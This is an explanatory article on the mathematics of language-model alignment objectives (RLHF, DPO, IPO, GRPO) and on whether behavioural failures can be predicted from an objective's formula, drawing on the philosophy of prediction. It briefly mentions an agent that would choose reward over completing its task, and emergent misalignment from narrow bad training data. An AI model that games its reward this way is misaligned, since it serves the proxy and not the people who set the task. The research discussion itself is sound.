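# Predicting behavioural failures of alignment objectives from their mathematics

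## The objectives used to align language models and the policies that optimize them

Alignment training aims to make a language model behave as people want: to answer questions accurately and decline requests it should not fulfil. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which such a model might follow with a question about the capital of Germany.

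An alignment objective is a formula for the quantity that this later training increases or decreases by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The formula is short, and its designers know all of it before training starts. This raises the question of how much of the trained model's misbehaviour one could predict from the formula alone, including failures that are not obvious from reading it. Answering it requires the formula for each objective and its *target distribution*, the behaviour that would optimize the objective exactly.

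### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

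A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. This product becomes tiny for responses of realistic length. For example, 500 tokens with probability 0.8 each give less than $10^{-48}$. Practitioners therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Below, "log-probability" always means the natural logarithm of the whole response's probability.

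The symbol $\pi$ stands for *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and reward. A policy assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is an entire response, so the policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so training cannot make some responses more likely without making others less likely. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before alignment training. Developers have usually already tuned it on example conversations.

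### From comparisons to a reward

Judgements about which of two responses is better are often easier to collect than ideal responses written by experts (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). In the usual procedure, the model generates two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks one. Labellers often differ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A preference is therefore best treated as the probability that a randomly chosen labeller would pick the first response over the second.

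The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such probabilities into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning a comparison is the response's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, this becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

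When two responses have equal rewards, labellers are split evenly between them. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, 73% of labellers prefer it. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 99.3% for a difference of 5. These percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

Developers estimate the rewards with a *reward model*, typically a language model fitted with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one, training minimizes

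$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state that the fitted probabilities are guaranteed to converge on the true ones as the data grow if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. That condition fails when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because one number per response cannot represent such a cycle.

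### KL divergence and the RLHF objective

Training the policy only to maximise the reward model's score raises two problems. First, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. This holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Second, the reward model may be accurate only on text resembling its training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses both problems by penalising the policy for moving away from the reference model.

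The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

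KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.51 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$ is 0.37. RLHF uses the first direction, which averages over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is small for dropping a response and large for shifting probability onto a rare one. A policy that never gives the 0.1 answer is only 0.11 nats from the reference model, while one that always gives it is 2.30 nats away.

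The RLHF objective, which training tries to maximize, is the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Developers choose the positive number $\beta$, which sets how much expected reward must increase to justify each additional nat of KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL term is an average over the policy's responses, so some implementations fold it into the reward by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled response. Others add it to the loss as a separate term.

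### The policy that maximizes it

The best possible policy has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Take $-\beta$ outside the sum, and write $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of its own exponential so that it can join the other logarithm:

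$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This has almost the form of a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms in the denominator do not sum to one over all responses and so are not a probability distribution. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

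The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so $J$ increases only if the divergence from $\pi^*$ shrinks. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The target distribution of RLHF is therefore the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled to sum to one.

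The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and control theory papers from 2005 and 2007, and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. Their interpretation separates the question of which distribution is optimal under the objective from the question of whether training reaches it. Whether training reaches it depends on the *learning dynamics*, the way the policy changes step by step, and on whether a real network can represent $\pi^*$.

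For example, suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.9 and the right answer B with probability 0.1. A has reward 0 and B has reward 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, A's weight stays at $0.9 \times e^{0} = 0.9$, and B's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.739$. Dividing each weight by their sum, $Z \approx 1.639$, gives A a probability of about 0.55 and B about 0.45.

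The optimal policy therefore still gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, and this results from the objective rather than from imperfect training. The policy has an expected reward of 0.45 and a KL divergence of 0.41 nats from the reference model, so its objective value is $0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.41 \approx 0.25$. Staying at the reference model would yield 0.10, and always giving the right answer would yield $1 - 0.5 \times 2.30 = -0.15$.

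Lowering $\beta$ changes the verdict quickly:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A (reward 0) | Probability of B (reward 1) | KL from reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The reason is easiest to see in the ratio of two probabilities, where $Z$ cancels:

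$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

A fixed reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by a factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives $\beta = 0.001$ as an example of weak regularization, where a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep the proportions they had under the reference model, because the exponential factor between them is 1.

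### Direct preference optimization

The formula for $\pi^*$ does not give a usable policy by itself, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate. RLHF avoids computing this sum by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them with the reward model, and adjusting the policy's parameters with a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, eliminates $Z$ from the objective. It trains on the recorded comparisons and needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

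The trick is to run the formula for the optimum backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, ask for which reward a given policy would be best. A shorthand keeps the algebra readable: let $s_\pi(y)$ be the amount by which a policy $\pi$ shifts a response's log-probability from its value under the reference model, so that $s_\pi = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for $r$ gives

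$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term drops out:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_{\pi^*}(y_w) - s_{\pi^*}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

What remains is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for its parameters), in place of $\pi^*$, and to fit it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

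$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - s_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

In the two-answer example, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of labellers prefer B, so the average DPO loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, this requires the log-odds of B over A to rise by 2, from the reference value of $-2.20$ to $-0.20$, which again gives B a probability of 0.45. More generally, Azar and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model has reached its own optimum. DPO also does not restrict the choice of reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any reward function there is a policy whose $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ matches it up to a constant for each prompt. These constants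 affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

The reference model stays fixed, so the loss on a given pair depends on one changing quantity only, the difference $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Suppose training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The difference grows by 2. It also grows by 2 if the two log-probabilities fall by 3 and by 5, and the loss is the same in both cases. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, has the same structure. For one pair, writing $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta\, s_{\pi_\theta}(y)$, it is

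$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, with equal weight. The weight is large while the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the margin in favour of the preferred response grows.

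### Automatically checked answers

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so people don't need to judge which answer is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checker that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the checker tests whether the answer is 77; for code, it runs unit tests. A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each, and gives answer $i$ the *advantage* $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one,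 within limits on how much a single update can change. If one answer in four is correct, it has an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three have about $-0.58$ each. If all four are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term still changes the parameters. GRPO usually includes the KL term in the loss, not in the reward.

Developers tend to combine these methods. Lambert describes the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model: roughly a million example conversations, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. Training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 relied much more on RLVR, and its final stage combined rewards for checked answers with preference-based rewards. For some newer models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers first train specialist models with extensive reinforcement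 learning and then distil them into one.

In these recipes, PPO-style methods and GRPO optimize approximations to the RLHF objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and some training runs omit the KL penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still consider the penalized objective a reasonable model of runs without the penalty. They argue that training starts at the reference model and rarely continues to convergence, so the policy tends to stay close to that model anyway.

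## What counts as predicting a failure from an objective

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best possible policy under an objective. A failure is something a trained model does when people use it. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs four premises:

1. The formula has the optimum, or the gradient, that the analyst derives.
2. The code computes that formula.
3. Training brings the policy near the optimum, or along the path that the analysis describes.
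4. The result carries over to prompts outside the training set, and people regard it as a failure.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose a company uses the RLHF objective to train a customer-service model to be courteous. The reward is 1 if a reply contains the word "sorry" and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Before training, the model apologises in 10% of its replies. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of an apology by $e^{1/0.25} \approx 54.6$, which raises the rate to about 86%. An analyst therefore predicts that the trained model will apologise in most of its replies, even to customers with nothing to complain about.

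The analyst may have the optimum wrong. If $\beta$ is really 2, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.65 and the optimal rate is 15%. Someone who considers only the reward, not the penalty, would miss this.

The code may compute something other than the mathematical objective. Suppose it searches for "sorry" in lower case, but the model apologises only at the start of a reply, where it writes "Sorry". Every reply then earns 0, only the penalty has an effect, and the rate stays at 10%. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes a machine learning model on five levels, from the mathematical specification of what it computes down to the program and its execution on hardware. An objective has similar levels, and this bug is below the top one, which the analyst's algebra describes.

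Training may stop short of the optimum, for instance because the company ends the run when the rate reaches 30%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". It argues that in practice the model almost surely does not, however well developers specify the objective, because networks cannot represent every function, data are imperfect and computing power is finite. Stopping early makes the apology problem milder, but it can also cause a failure. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent whose optimal policy was to seek a piece of cheese. If training had ended at an earlier checkpoint, the agent's policy would have differed from the one its designer might have intended.

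Finally, the habit may not spread, or may not matter. If all the training prompts are complaints about late parcels, the model might apologise in 86% of its replies to those but in only 10% of its replies to questions about opening hours. Or it might apologise to everyone, and customers might like it. What a model learns only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that learned to treat white animals as dogs, a rule that worked on the pictures in its training set. *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes an agent that merely gets a lot of reward from one that would reliably choose reward over completing its task, and either could get high reward in training.

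The last of the four premises probably has the least mathematical support. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats alignment as a mismatch between what developers want and the proxy they train on, and says that the field lacks a general theory of how the two relate. In its example, a driving model that imitates people can lower its average error by improving on routine trips while responding less safely to rare hazards.

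If the company observes an apology rate of 10%, it can't tell from that number alone what went wrong. Either the capital letter or a learning rate close to zero could explain it. Hilary Putnam made the general point about physics, as *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) recounts. A theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, it is unclear whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. A successful prediction doesn't show that they are all correct either, because two errors can cancel.

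### What the analyst has to measure

The factor of 54.6 follows from the reward and $\beta$ alone, so calculating it is an *objective-only analysis*. The figure of 86% also depends on how often the model apologised beforehand, which someone had to measure, so it comes from a *model-aware analysis*. If the model had apologised only once in 1,000 replies beforehand, the same factor would have raised the rate to only 5%, and customers might never have noticed.

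Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components of a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the objective, and the learning rule with its starting parameters. An objective-only analysis uses just one of these, although researchers can inspect the other three as well. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and gradient, and they say the difficulty lies in how the components interact. Some failures seem to depend mainly on the data, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Forecasters can also predict failures with hardly any use of the objective's formula. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, and estimates the probability that training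 will make the failure noticeably worse.

Analyses also differ in whether they describe the optimum or the learning dynamics. The apology example is simple enough to show both in one line. Let $p$ be the probability of an apology, $z$ its log-odds, and $z_0$ the log-odds before training. If $z$ is the only thing training can adjust, the gradient of the objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\big[1 - \beta\,(z - z_0)\big]$$

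The bracket reaches zero when the log-odds have risen by $1/\beta = 4$, which is the same optimum as before. The factor $p(1-p)$ controls how fast the policy approaches it. At the start, this factor is 0.09 for a model that apologises in 10% of replies and about 0.001 for one that apologises in 1 of every 1,000. The second model's first step would therefore be about 90 times smaller.

A claim about an objective's optimum holds for any training algorithm that reaches it. A claim about the training dynamics can be correct even if a run never comes close to the optimum, but it needs assumptions about how the policy changes during training. These are hard to justify for a real network, which has billions of parameters shared across all prompts. Likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls while the DPO loss improves, is largely a question about the training dynamics.

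### When the derivation came

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that in machine learning, a "prediction" is any output a model produces for an input. In the stricter scientific sense, a prediction is a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions.

The 86% figure is an *advance prediction* if the analyst publishes it before anyone trains the model. Suppose instead that customers have already complained about the apologies when the analyst works out the formula. If the analyst states that halving $\beta$ would raise the rate to 99.7%, and a new run then confirms it, this is a *prediction of a new consequence* of a known phenomenon. If the analyst only shows why the apologies occurred, the derivation is a *retrodiction*.

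Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely state beforehand what a model will do. The main exception they give is the scaling laws that forecast a model's pretraining loss from its size and computing budget. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the field's predictions typically hold only in closely related settings.

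Philosophers have long disputed whether the order matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes. A theory *accommodates* evidence if its author built it to fit that evidence. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

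Patrick Maher makes the case for prediction in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* with a thought experiment about coin flips. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in $6 \times 10^{29}$, so the second person is much more likely to have a reliable method.

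The opposing view is that the support for a derivation does not depend on when it was made. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, sees what fraction are black, and proposes that the urn contains about that fraction. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it comes straight from them. Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Having called them in advance then gives almost no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern.

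The opponents are surely right about the algebra, since the derivation of $\pi^*$ is equally valid for a model trained last year and one trained next year. But the algebra is only the first of the four premises, and an analyst who already knows the outcome has a lot of freedom in choosing the others. The analyst can try one simplified network after another, or one account of how training proceeds after another, until the theorem matches the experiment. The encyclopedia describes related worries about fudged hypotheses and theories that fit noisy data too closely.

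John Worrall's practical check for this is to ask whether the theorist needed the evidence to fix a free parameter. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. Suppose a company trains without a KL penalty and sees an apology rate of 86%. An analyst might say that the run behaved as if $\beta$ were 0.25. The observed rate doesn't support the formula, because for any rate between 10% and 100% there is a value of $\beta$ that would have matched it. If the same value then gives the right rate for a second habit with a different reward, the formula has passed a test, regardless of when that second rate was observed.

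Dates also matter for a reason that holds whoever wins the philosophical argument. The question is whether people can foresee failures, and even a rigorous retrodiction gave no one advance warning. Definitions that ignore dates can miss this. Under Roger White's definition, which Pizzochero and Ratti adopt as their starting point, a theory predicts a fact if it entails the fact and nobody constructed it to do so. The formula for $\pi^*$ was already in control theory papers in the 2000s, so by this definition it predicts the constant apologies even if no one drew the consequence until customers complained.

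### False alarms and misses

Published work probably makes derivations look more reliable than they are, because a theorist who derives a failure but finds no sign of it in a trained model may have nothing to publish. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes an aversion to negative results in the field and argues that HARKing, the practice of forming hypotheses after the results are known, makes it worse. When a theorem and a matching experiment appear in the same paper, readers often can't tell which came first.

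The best measurements of this bias come from other subjects. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that compared machine learning with standard methods for solving equations of fluid flow. In 76 of them the authors claimed that machine learning did better, and in 4 that it did worse. They also looked at 60 papers on a machine learning technique widely known to be slower than the standard methods. Only 8% of these mentioned the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers where the comparison was favourable. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that a journal had agreed to publish before the results were in. These figures can't be transferred to alignment research, though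 it is hard to see why alignment research would be free of the same bias.

The other distortion comes from indiscriminate warnings. An analyst who predicts that every objective will lead to some kind of misbehaviour will be right very often, but won't help developers decide which objective to avoid. Karl Popper similarly criticised theories flexible enough to explain any conceivable observation.

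Weather forecasters ran into the scoring problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the totals:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on every occasion would have been right 98.2% of the time. The philosopher C. S. Peirce then proposed scoring forecasts by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so his score was $0.549 - 0.026 = 0.523$. A forecaster who always announced a tornado would score $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as one who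 never did.

Calculating Peirce's score requires the number of quiet occasions, which has no obvious equivalent in alignment because nobody can list all the failures that no one predicted and that never happened. One of Gilbert's measures doesn't need that number. It divides the hits by the total of hits, false alarms and misses. Finley scores 28 out of 123, or 23%, and constant alarms would score under 2%. Gilbert warned that this ratio depends on how common the event is, so it is a poor way to compare forecasters of different things. Still, an assessment of alignment forecasts has to include both kinds of error that the ratio includes, which are failures that analysts derived but that did not appear, and failures that appeared without anyone having derived them.

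### Questions to ask of each case

- What exactly did the analyst derive, and does it concern the optimum or the path of training?
- Which assumptions does the derivation need, and does it require measurements of the particular model or data?
- Did anyone check that the real code, a realistic training run and new prompts behave as the derivation requires?
- Did the statement come before the observation? If not, did the analyst need the observation to choose an assumption or set a parameter?
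- Would the same reasoning also have predicted failures that did not occur?

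## DPO on near-certain preferences: a KL penalty that stops working

DPO inherits its KL penalty from RLHF, and $\beta$ is supposed to control how far the policy moves from the reference model. In October 2023, about five months after DPO appeared, Azar and colleagues showed that $\beta$ loses this control when one answer wins every comparison. They derived this from the formula alone and proposed a replacement loss in the same paper. Their experiments used a handful of fixed answers and no language model, so the result was still a prediction for language models.

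### A general objective with an adjustable transform

Azar and colleagues start from $p(y \succ y')$, the share of labellers who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. The policy supplies $y$, and a fixed distribution $\mu$, usually the model that generated the training data, supplies its opponent $y'$. A non-decreasing function $\Psi$ converts each share into a score, and the KL penalty stays as it was:

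$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with the average score of $y$ against $\mu$ as its reward, so the formula for $\pi^*$ applies with that score in place of $r$.

Let $\Psi$ be the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model $q = \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, so the log-odds are $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over the competing responses $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so with this transform the general objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

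The log-odds have no upper limit. They are 0 at 50% support, 2.3 at 91%, 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. Raising a response's support from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds as much to its score as raising it from 50% to 91%, which is an odd thing to reward.

### What unanimity does to the optimum

Take two answers, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference model, and let a share $q$ of labellers prefer A. The optimal odds of A over B are

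$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $q = 1$, the odds are infinite for every finite $\beta$, and B gets zero probability. The penalty cannot prevent this because the reward is infinite, while dropping B entirely gives a KL divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats and therefore a finite penalty of $0.69\beta$.

| Labellers who prefer A | Log-odds | Optimal probability of A, $\beta = 1$ | Optimal probability of A, $\beta = 10$ |
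|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.80 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 |

A strong penalty works well until the last row. When only one labeller in a million prefers B, the optimal policy at $\beta = 10$ still gives B a fifth of the probability. People almost never agree that closely, so the result would matter little in practice if it applied only to true preferences.

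This failure matters because developers fit DPO to recorded labels, which can be unanimous even when people's preferences are not. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and three people chosen at random label the pair. All three choose A with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The fitted optimum then gives B zero probability, although at $\beta = 10$ the optimum for the true preference would give it 47%. In another 0.8% of cases all three choose B, and the fitted optimum gives zero probability to A, the answer most people prefer.

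The problem is worse when each pair has only one label, because the recorded share is then always 0% or 100%, and one time in five it favours the wrong answer. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public preference datasets have this form. The policies that minimize the DPO loss on these datasets do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

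### Why RLHF might escape, and how IPO caps the reward

In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because fitting unanimous labels exactly requires an infinite reward gap. But developers regularize reward models and stop training them early, so the fitted gap stays finite. If the gap is 5, the reward model gives A a 99.3% chance of being preferred, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 10$ gives A a probability of 0.62. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference model. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument. It is plausible, but Azar and colleagues' 2023 paper does not test it experimentally.

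Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$. A response's reward is then its average win rate against $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. In the two-answer example with unanimous labels, A's win rate is 3/4 and B's is 1/4, counting a match between identical answers as half a win. The optimal probability of A is therefore $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$.

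With $s_\pi = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as before, the IPO loss for a recorded pair is

$$\left(s_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - s_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, while the IPO loss reaches zero at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it.

A fixed target has its own problems. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that zero IPO loss can leave the worse response ranked higher. If the reference model gives the worse answer nine times the probability of the better one and $\beta = 0.5$, perfect training shifts the log-odds by 1, and the policy still gives the worse answer more than three times the probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that extra evidence for a preference can weaken it. If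 the data contain one comparison in which C beats B and one in which B beats A, adding a third in which C beats A shrinks the gap between C and A by a third under IPO, because the new pair has the same target gap as each of the other two.

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on a bandit problem, a repeated choice among fixed actions with no prompt. The dataset held three comparisons among three actions, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. The policy had one adjustable number per action. They trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. With DPO, the policy learned to always choose *a* at every penalty strength they tried. With IPO, it stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

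This result confirms the algebra but tests little else. Each step used nine comparisons sampled from the same set of three, so training repeated each comparison about 54,000 times, whereas language model developers often stop after one pass through their data.

### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The analysis so far concerns the odds between two responses in the dataset. DPO's loss depends only on these odds, so it does not determine the two responses' total probability or how the rest is distributed among other responses.

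Fisch and colleagues assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that the policy has a separate parameter for each response, and that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. They show that a policy then minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every dispreferred response zero probability and every preferred response some probability, however small. Suppose a preferred response has probability $10^{-6}$, the dispreferred one has $10^{-60}$, and the reference model gave them equal probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on this pair is about 0.000004, close to the minimum of zero, yet nearly all the remaining probability could be on responses that nobody labelled.

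The second assumption is false for real networks, which share parameters across responses. But Fisch and colleagues argue that it is more realistic than it looks, because a model has billions of parameters and a typical pair has only one or a few labels. The result identifies which policies are optimal, but it gives no reason to expect training to pick a bad one.

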